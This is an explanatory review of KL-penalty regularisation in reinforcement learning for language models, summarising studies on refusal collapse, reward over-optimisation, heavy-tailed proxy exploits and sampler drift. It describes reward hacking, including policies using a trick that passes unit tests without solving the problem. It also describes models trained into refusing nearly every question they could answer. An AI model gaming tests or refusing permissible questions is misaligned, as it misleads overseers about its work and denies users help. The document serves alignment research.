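To discourage language models from guessing, some developers give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An answer with probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the best policy answers only when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 when λ = 4.5. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that reinforcement learning with this reward and a reverse-KL penalty can instead produce a model that refuses nearly every question.

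The simulations use two equally common kinds of question, easy and hard. When the model answers, it is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones. At λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one earns −3.4. A policy that answers everything averages −1.475, one that refuses everything gets 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.225.

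The decision to answer works like the choice between two responses. If a is the probability of answering, v its log-odds and m the average reward for answering, the gradient of the penalised reward is

a(1 − a) · [m − β · (v − v_ref)]

If β were small and each question had its own parameter, the policy would learn to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. But a neural network shares parameters between questions. Because the average answer loses points, training first makes the model less likely to answer any question, easy or hard. Once it rarely answers, a(1 − a) is close to zero, so the model learns to distinguish easy questions from hard ones very slowly, and the penalty hardly pulls it back towards answering.

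In their analysis, the collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the policy sometimes samples a refusal, and the decision to answer depends on a shared confidence signal with a limited range. Because the range is limited, the model can separate easy questions from hard ones only by giving the signal a large weight, and this weight grows very slowly once the model has nearly stopped answering.

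Che and colleagues also calculate the critical β above which refusing everything has a lower penalised reward than the starting model. This critical β is the starting model's average loss per question divided by the KL of total refusal. If the starting model answers each question with probability a₀, that KL is −log(1 − a₀). They give the critical values below for a model calibrated to public leaderboard results.

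| Share of questions the starting model answers | KL of refusing everything (nats) | Critical β |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.139 |
| 88% | 2.12 | 0.116 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.089 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.060 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.041 |

The critical β falls slowly as refusals become rarer because the KL grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Nearly all of these values are above the range of 0.001 to 0.05 that the paper treats as typical. The comparison shows only that the penalty doesn't rule out total refusal. A policy that answers selectively can still score higher, so whether training gets stuck at total refusal depends on how the policy changes during training.

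### The speed of the collapse

A simplified calculation shows how the answer rate falls. Let D be the average loss per answered question. When a is small, the log-odds of answering fall at a rate of about D · a, and a is roughly proportional to eᵛ. The answer rate therefore changes at a rate of about −D · a², which leads to

a(t) ≈ 1/(D · t)

after a long time t. Falling from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as long as falling from 10% to 1%. The mean reward is about −D · a, so it rises towards zero while the model becomes useless, and the training curve looks like steady improvement.

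The full theorem covers the case where the model becomes more selective as it trains. For a limited period, it bounds the average loss between constant multiples of 1/(t · log² t) and 1/t. In the simulation, the penalty offset at most 0.8% of the reward's push during that period. The policy eventually became selective enough for its mean reward to turn positive. This took 11,842 units of training time at β = 0.0001 and 8,745 at β = 0.01, so a hundredfold increase in β shortened the time by only about a quarter.

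With the forward KL, the collapse would stop much earlier. As the answer rate a falls, the penalty's pull towards answering approaches β · a₀, while the reward's push away from answering shrinks to D · a, so the two balance at an answer rate of β · a₀/D. With β = 0.01, a₀ = 0.88 and D = 1.475, this rate is 0.6%, so the policy still samples some answers and can learn from them. With the reverse KL, the corresponding floor is about 10⁻¹³ in one of the paper's examples at β = 0.01. A bonus for randomness doesn't help either, because its gradient contains the same vanishing factor as the reverse KL's.

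GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, has the forward-KL gradient on average, but that may not be enough to restore a collapsed policy that almost never answers. Almost all of the gradient towards answering comes from samples in which the policy does answer. At an answer rate of 0.00001, the policy has to generate about 100,000 responses before it is likely to produce an answer. Until then, the sampled gradient is close to zero, whatever its average.

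### How group normalisation changes the rule

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation adds a second problem, because it can cancel out the size of a penalty. Suppose a policy refuses 15 times out of 16, earning 0 each time, and gives one wrong answer, which earns −4.5. The group's mean reward is −0.28 and its standard deviation is 1.09, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87. Its advantage would be the same if it had earned −1. A single correct answer among 15 refusals has an advantage of +3.87.

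When answers are this rare, the size of λ no longer matters. Training encourages answering whenever the answer is right more than half the time, even though the intended threshold is 0.82 at λ = 4.5. For example, the policy should refuse a question with q = 0.7, because answering it earns −0.65 on average, but GRPO pushes the policy towards answering. When answers are common in the group, GRPO pushes it towards refusing, as intended. The answer rate on questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82 therefore settles around one divided by the group size.

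Some software discards groups in which every response has the same reward and generates replacements. Each update is then more informative but requires many more responses, so the policy collapses just as far for a given number of responses. The software applies the penalty once per update, so with groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.001, the penalty acts 125 times less often for the same amount of generated text.

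### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The first token of each response could only mean "answer" or "refuse". They subtracted a leave-one-out baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not have caused a collapse. They then tested the policy on 500 held-out questions that the model usually answered correctly.

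In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and was at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. The model had not lost the ability to answer correctly, because it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to respond. When the researchers removed the reward from the hard questions but kept the penalty on them, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the penalty gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

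A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates before returning to 1.0. A run stopped before this recovery would have ended with a model that almost never answered.

These results come from one family of models, and the researchers chose mixtures of questions where answering everything would lose points. They did not test refusals in ordinary prose, where no single token decides whether the model answers. Two earlier projects reported fewer false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues note that both used λ = 1 and suggest that the projects' training questions may have been easy enough to make answering worthwhile on average.

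### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

Their repair is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c. Developers then hide answers whose confidence is below the threshold when people use the model. The training reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, whose average is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. Its gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which does not shrink as c approaches zero. There is no refusal action to cut off the reward signal.

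The weight α must be greater than 1, because the Brier score alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate. If a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, it averages 0.79 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.91 when it is right 10% of the time, because its failures are easier to predict. With α = 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, this reward increased the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, the final share answered was 98% and the final accuracy was 94%. A small linear predictor estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the runs don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

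### When a single token dominates

The penalty can also become too strong. The log-ratio grows without limit as a token's reference probability approaches zero, and k3 grows even faster as the policy's own probability approaches zero. The table compares a token that the policy has started using with one that it has stopped using. A positive push makes the token less likely, and training multiplies the push by β.

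| Token | π | π_ref | k1 | k3 | Push from k2 in the loss | Push from k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken up | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned | 0.000001 | 0.1 | −11.5 | 99,987 | −11.5 | −99,999 |

The first kind of token can appear when a task requires something the reference model almost never writes, such as an unfamiliar marker for calling a tool. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, each such token reduces the reward by 0.66. A response that needs five of them receives a total penalty of 3.3, more than three times the reward for a correct answer.

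With k3 in the loss, the push against a newly favoured token never exceeds 1, however improbable the token is under the reference model. But the push to restore the abandoned token is about 100, even after multiplying by a β of 0.001.

The same token does more harm when k3 is in the reward, because the penalty then makes the token even less likely. At β = 0.05, one of the coefficients Shah and colleagues tested, the penalty on this token would subtract about 5,000 from its response's reward. With five responses per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline that includes the penalty, each of the other four responses would get an advantage of about +1,250, whether it is right or wrong.

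Such extreme tokens are rare, but milder versions of the same effect could help explain why their training collapsed with this placement. The researchers suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse. In a small model of binary sequences, where they could calculate the exact gradient, putting k3 in the reward gave the most biased gradient of the four placements.

Tokens that the current policy has abandoned are more common in text from an older sampler. If that sampler still gives the abandoned token in the table a probability of 0.0001, the token adds an average of 10 nats to k3 at that position, compared with 0.1 nats under the current policy. Without an importance weight, the token's average contribution to the penalty is therefore a hundred times too large.

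### What clamping does

Developers can prevent these spikes by clamping the penalty, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Clamping protects individual updates but biases the estimate.

Suppose a position has two possible tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the policy gives the second only 0.000001. The true reverse KL is 0.105 nats. k3 is 0.005 for the common token and 99,987 for the rare one, and its average matches the true KL only because the rare token's value is so large. If the software caps k3 at 10, the average falls to 0.005, about a twentieth of the true KL.

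Without the clamp, the estimate is still 0.005 in about 99% of batches of 10,000 samples from this position, because the rare token never appears in them. In the other 1%, the estimate jumps to about 10 nats or more. Clamping removes these occasional huge overestimates, leaving the estimate consistently too low. k1 is 0.105 for the common token, so it is almost right here even when the rare token is never sampled.

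Clamping affects training differently depending on where the penalty is applied. When the penalty is in the loss, a clamped value is constant and has zero gradient, so the tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest from the reference model are not pulled back. Clamping the size of the gradient instead would keep a limited pull toward the reference model.

When the penalty is part of the reward, clamping limits the penalty on a token but does not remove it. If k1 is clamped at 10 nats, a token with a log-ratio of 30 receives the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10. This weakens the policy's incentive to avoid text that is extremely improbable under the reference model, which is the text the penalty was meant to discourage.

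### Uneven pressure within a response

Even without extreme tokens, a summed penalty doesn't affect all parts of a response equally. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a reasoning model's output into long solution attempts and short decisions about whether to accept the result or try again. Suppose a response contains three 300-token attempts, each followed by a one-token decision. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.02 nats, the attempts contribute 18 nats to the sum and the decisions contribute 0.06.

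They conclude that the penalty mainly restrains how the model writes solutions and leaves it relatively free to learn when to revise them. This would help explain why reinforcement learning can teach self-correction. Their reasoning relies on the same arithmetic as Ye and colleagues' argument about answer tokens, but here the freedom to change a few tokens is useful.

The argument assumes that the average log-ratio is similar for the decisions and the routine working, but training may change the decisions a great deal and the routine working very little. The calculation also leaves out part of the penalty for retrying. When the penalty is in the reward and the algorithm credits each token with all the reward that follows, a decision to retry also incurs the penalty on the next attempt. In the example, that adds 6 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.3 at β = 0.05, while stopping adds nothing.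 The penalty could therefore discourage self-correction. A token-level penalty in the loss doesn't have this effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiplication. On products of three-digit and nine-digit numbers, larger than any in training, the model trained by reinforcement learning was right 34% of the time, while one trained on worked examples of self-correction was never right. On harder problems, the reinforcement-learning model also kept rejecting about half of its wrong first answers, while the other model almost stopped rejecting them. This supports the idea that the decisions matter, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty, so it can't show that uneven pressure caused the difference.

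*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) proposes relaxing the penalty on critical tokens, where one choice can determine whether the whole response succeeds. For example, a response might end with a choice between two tokens, where the correct one earns a reward of 1 but has a probability of only 1% under the reference model. If β is 0.2, the optimal policy chooses the correct token 60% of the time. With a tenth of the penalty at that position, it chooses the correct token almost every time.

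The proposal to relax the penalty at critical tokens depends on the reward being right at those tokens. The critical tokens include the one that determines whether the model answers in Che and colleagues' experiment, and the final answer in Ye and colleagues' majority vote. Relaxing the penalty there would have removed some of the little restraint these policies had before they collapsed.

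## Does the penalty prevent over-optimisation of a flawed reward?

In the refusal and majority-vote experiments, the researchers knew how the reward could mislead the policy. Developers usually don't know where a learned reward model is wrong, and they rely on the penalty to keep the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately. In the main experiment on this question, the penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve its quality at a given KL.

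### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation takes many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and used the gold model's scores to label the better response in each pair. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's scores, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

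They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the best of 30,000 responses to this riddle had a good gold score again. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

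For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The score is measured relative to the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula came from trying several curves, not from a theory, and it fails near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. If x is d divided by the value of d at the peak, the gold score is x · (1 − log x) times its maximum, whatever a and b are. The table follows from this expression.

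| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Gold score, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 10 | −48% |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping at half or twice the ideal KL loses little. At 7.4 times the ideal KL, the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score is much higher.

Best-of-n sampling followed a different curve, d · (a − b · d), with its own constants. Its KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats for n = 60,000. The researchers chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same amount of over-optimisation. Knowing that a KL is safe for one method is therefore little help in choosing a safe KL for the other.

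In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxies had a lower *b* but about the same *a*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

The design leaves out the difference between the gold model and what people want. A proxy that shares the gold model's architecture and training may also share its mistakes. Over-optimisation against human judgement could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest.

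### The penalty as early stopping

None of the reinforcement-learning runs described so far used a penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold score was the same for every β. A larger β only made the KL level off sooner, so a developer could have reached the same KL and gold score by stopping a run without a penalty early.

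The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL. This agrees with the theory, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL. But the gold score didn't rise with it, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors. A developer comparing the runs by proxy score would have concluded that the penalty improved the policy.

Early stopping still helps when a run would otherwise continue far past the peak. A peak in the gold curve would explain why labelers preferred intermediate coefficients in the InstructGPT sweep, since a large β stops the policy before the peak and a β of zero lets it go past. But neither the proxy score nor the KL shows where the peak is, so to find it a developer needs human ratings or some other measure of quality that the policy isn't optimising.

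Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of the KL, so even the runs without a penalty (β = 0) were partly restrained. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

### Reward and the square root of KL

The proxy scores in these experiments eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Gao and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues found a similar relation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which increased the sizes of the policy and reward model together instead of keeping the policy size fixed.

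A simple case gives the same relation. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting each response by exp(r/β), as in the formula for π*, raises the mean score by 1/β and produces a KL of 1/(2β²). The gain in proxy reward is therefore √(2 · KL). The first nat of KL raises the mean by 1.41, but the tenth by only 0.23.

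A real training run may not follow the optimal policies, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for their proxy scores. The relation is also no evidence that training is going well, because it describes the proxy score, which keeps rising with √KL after the gold score has started to fall.

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold score fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length makes them worse.

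### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO can still over-optimise, even though they never query a reward model on unfamiliar responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three of these methods, at seven values of β, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

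As β fell and the KL grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model over-optimised most readily and reached much higher KL values than the larger models at the same β.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the results support a curve with a peak more than Gao and colleagues' particular formula.

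The choice of loss affected over-optimisation. One of the other methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with (m − 1)², where m is the margin from DPO's formula. This loss is lowest when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Unlike DPO's loss, it rises if the difference grows beyond that. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

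Correcting for the known tendency of direct preference methods to produce longer and longer responses was less successful. The researchers added a term to the loss that discouraged length, but the win rate still peaked and then fell. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out comparisons predicted the win rate.

### An enormous reward for a small KL

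In the experiments so far, quality fell only after the policy had moved a considerable distance from the reference model. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can sometimes get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

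Suppose that, for responses from the reference model, the probability of a proxy reward above t is t⁻³ for every t above 1. A reward above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now take a policy that draws 1% of its responses from this extreme group and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its mean proxy reward is higher by at least about 10,000. Its reverse KL is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹⁸) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.368 − 0.010 = 0.36 nats

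An extreme response has a log-ratio of 37 nats, but only one response in a hundred is extreme. Raising the threshold and moving less probability above it gives the same reward with an even smaller KL divergence.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Rise in mean proxy reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1% | At least 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | At least 10,000 | 0.0045 |
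| 10¹⁰ | 0.0001% | At least 10,000 | 0.000054 |

In the last row, only one response in a million has changed. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can't have changed by more than a millionth.

The theorem covers every heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any target mean reward and any positive limit on the KL, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. The proof uses the same approach as the example. Shifting a share c/t of the responses to rewards above t raises the mean by at least about c and adds roughly (c/t) · log(1/p) to the KL, where p is the reference probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the added KL goes to zero as t increases.

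Raising β doesn't help. Even with β = 1,000, the penalty in the first row of the table is only about 360 for a reward of 10,000. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z(x) also diverges for every β, so the formula for π* no longer defines a policy.

If the reward has a light tail, limiting the KL also limits the reward. When the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the mean reward by 10,000 takes a KL of about 10,000 nats. When rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it takes 50 million nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

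### How far the theorem reaches

The good outcome depends heavily on the errors being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that makes errors only on middling responses, though its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then belong to middling responses with large positive errors, because an accurate score that high would require an exceptionally good response. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore can't keep raising quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

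Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model's scores for 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, though its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and a mean reward less than 0.03 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that would raise the mean reward more.

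The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A policy-gradient update can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, and the policy would never sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless earlier updates had made that response much more likely. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both grow during training, which could still improve true quality. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL at a fixed target, because training might then reduce quality to make the policy's rare exploits more extreme.

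The theorem's extreme case cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as the usual score of 1 or 0 from a checker. Developers could also bound a learned reward by clipping it, but this can create a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would learn to ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

Even a bounded reward allows ordinary exploits. Suppose the reference model solves a coding problem correctly with probability 10⁻⁹ and produces a trick that passes the unit tests without solving the problem with probability 10⁻⁶. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Because equal rewards preserve the reference odds, π* uses the trick a thousand times as often as the correct solution at every β. β must be above 0.072 to make the trick less likely than failure, but below 0.048 to make the correct solution more likely than failure.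 Any penalty strong enough to suppress the trick also suppresses the correct solution, because the KL depends on how unlikely a response is under the reference model, not on whether it is correct.

### Limiting movement or improving the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bound on how much a policy can exploit the reward model's errors at a given KL. If h(y) is the size of the reward model's error on response y, then for every positive λ

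average of h over π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of exp(λ · h) over π_ref)]

Suppose the reward model is accurate on 99.9% of the reference model's responses and badly wrong on the other 0.1%. With the best λ, the bound gives the largest share of a policy's responses that can be mis-scored at each KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reverse KL (nats) | Largest possible share of badly scored responses |
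|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 80% |

A small KL limits the damage here, but the limit weakens quickly as the KL grows. The policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments were 27 to 45 nats from the reference model when they performed best, far beyond the range where this bound helps. With heavy-tailed errors, the second term is infinite for every λ, so the bound gives no protection at any KL, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies.

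Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty misses the main problem, because the policy still maximises the same flawed reward, only within a smaller region. They call the penalty a last-resort hedge and recommend correcting the reward instead. Gao and colleagues' results support them on one point, since better proxies raised the highest gold score and the penalty did not.

Collecting new comparisons during training can improve the reward. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of training a fresh reward model at each of k equally spaced stages. On their fitted curve, this adds b · d · log k to the gold score, so the peak is k times as high and comes at k times the value of d. They assume that a and b stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances √KL add up across stages, and they expect the calculation to fail when k is large.

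Wang and colleagues' method needs no new comparisons. It assumes a limit on the total error in the proxy scores for a prompt, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same corrected scores. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 2, 1.8 and 0, and the total error can be as large as 1. A policy that always gives the first response has a regret of 0.8 if the second response's true score is 2.8. Giving the first response 60% of the time and the second 40% reduces the worst-case regret to 0.48. In training, the method approximates this by adding a bonus to the proxy score. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives.

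They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a small proxy reward model and a larger gold one. The table shows the largest improvement in gold score over the starting policy for some of the methods, averaged over five seeds. None of the runs had a KL penalty.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary reward | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
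| PPO, ordinary reward | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features (InfoRM) | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Protection against the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Protection against the worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The last two methods in the table peaked at almost the same KL, but one had nearly twice the gold score of the other. The choice of reward can therefore matter a great deal at a fixed distance from the reference model. But three of the four attempts in the table to improve the reward did worse than leaving it unchanged, so trying to improve it is not yet a reliable approach.

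The winning method also relied on information that may be unavailable in practice. The researchers used the gold model's scores on a pilot set to estimate how wrong the proxy might be, and the table shows results for the checkpoint with the best gold score, which amounts to perfect early stopping. The method still depends on the KL. It assumes that the proxy's possible error grows with the KL, so training relies less on the proxy as the model moves further from the reference model.

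Since β was zero throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have raised or lowered any of these scores. A developer can also use both remedies, improving the reward and limiting how far the policy moves.

### Varying β with a reward based on confidence

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues varied β with an exploitable reward. They trained code-generation models without unit tests by rewarding them for confidence in their own output. Confident answers are somewhat more likely to be correct, so the reward is useful at first. But a model can become more confident without solving more problems.

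They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. Each of the four rewards measured confidence differently. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and token entropy rewards low randomness in the same distributions. Trajectory entropy uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose, and probability disparity uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

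Accuracy rose early in training with all four rewards and then fell. With self-certainty and no penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, while the average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to about 600. A comparison run that used real unit tests as the reward reached 15.4% at step 100, and its responses stayed long. The table compares runs without a penalty to runs with β = 0.005.

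| Reward | β | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Response length at the end (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0 | 15.2% | 9.3% | 607 |
| Self-certainty | 0.005 | 15.0% | 13.0% | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 0 | 16.6% | 13.9% | 8,100 |
| Token entropy | 0.005 | 16.0% | 12.7% | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 0 | 15.1% | 13.9% | 8,000 |
| Trajectory entropy | 0.005 | 15.3% | 14.2% | 1,170 |
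| Probability disparity | 0 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 8,180 |
| Probability disparity | 0.005 | 15.9% | 14.1% | 1,170 |

The penalty did not prevent collapse with any of the rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, it slowed the growth of confidence and the loss of randomness. With the other three, it changed the form of the collapse. Responses ran to nearly the maximum length without the penalty and became very short with it. Final accuracy with the penalty was slightly higher for two of these three rewards and lower for the third, token entropy.

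The self-certainty rows exaggerate the benefit, because the 13.0% with the penalty comes from step 80 and the 9.3% without it from step 200. The run with the penalty might have fallen just as far if it had continued. The other differences are around one percentage point, or about three of the 279 test problems. Jin and colleagues describe the runs without a penalty inconsistently. In the main text, they report that responses became short with all four rewards by step 100, but in the appendix they report near-maximum lengths for three of them.

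A coefficient of 0.005 probably had so little effect because the penalty was very small compared with the advantage. During training without a penalty, the entropy of the model's output fell from about 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 nats per token. If the text stayed about as probable under the reference model, this fall added roughly 0.9 nats of KL per token. By a rough calculation, the penalty would then be 0.0045, while a typical advantage after GRPO's normalisation is around 1. A much larger coefficient might have held the policy in place, but the study tested only 0 and 0.005.

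The penalty had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, preserving more randomness without substantially improving final accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, however, the self-certainty reward worked well without any penalty. After 105 steps the model solved 41.5% of the problems, compared with 34.6% after training with real unit tests. Because the reward worked much better for some models than others, a β chosen to limit the damage in one model could have held back a real improvement in another.

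## Can training stay stable without the penalty?

Many recent recipes set β to zero, which avoids having to choose a value for it. They still limit how far the policy can move from the sampler, the copy that generated the training text, but they don't limit how far the reward can move it from the reference model.

### Two kinds of drift

A policy can be far from its reference model but close to its sampler. Suppose that, late in training, a token has a probability of 0.10 under the reference model, 0.40 under the sampler and 0.42 under the policy. The policy's log-ratio for that token is 1.44 nats against the reference model and 0.05 nats against the sampler.

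At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, but the training software and the text-generation software (the sampler) can still give the same token different probabilities. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the sampler gives it 0.13, the log-ratio against the sampler is −0.26 nats. The log-ratio against the reference model is zero, so the KL penalty does not correct this gap.

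Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes two causes of drift from the sampler. The first is delay during generation. An agent that uses tools may need minutes to finish a task, so the machines that generate text keep using an old copy of the policy while other machines update it. The second is that generation and training use different software. Programs built for fast generation round numbers differently from training programs, and may store the parameters less precisely or adjust the probabilities before choosing a token. The two programs can therefore compute different probabilities even when they run the same version of the policy.

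Such a gap matters because a policy-gradient update assumes the policy generated the text. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.00001, the token appears in the training text 100 times as often as it should, and without a correction its influence on the update is too large by the same factor.

Long responses make the problem worse. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy:

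true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

Here T is the maximum length of a response in tokens, ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy and the sampler at any position. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 0.001, the subtracted term is 0.02 for 100 tokens, 2 for 1,000 tokens and 200 for 10,000 tokens. The true improvement cannot exceed 1, so at 1,000 tokens the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and real updates often work well even when it guarantees nothing, but it shows why a gap between the policy and the sampler that is harmless in short responses can ruin training on long ones.

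Lambert reports the same pattern from TMax, the recipe for terminal agents. Training became less stable when the agents took more than 10 turns and showed no instability when they took fewer than 5. He concludes that drift from the sampler now causes the most important failures in training such agents.

### The case for removing the penalty

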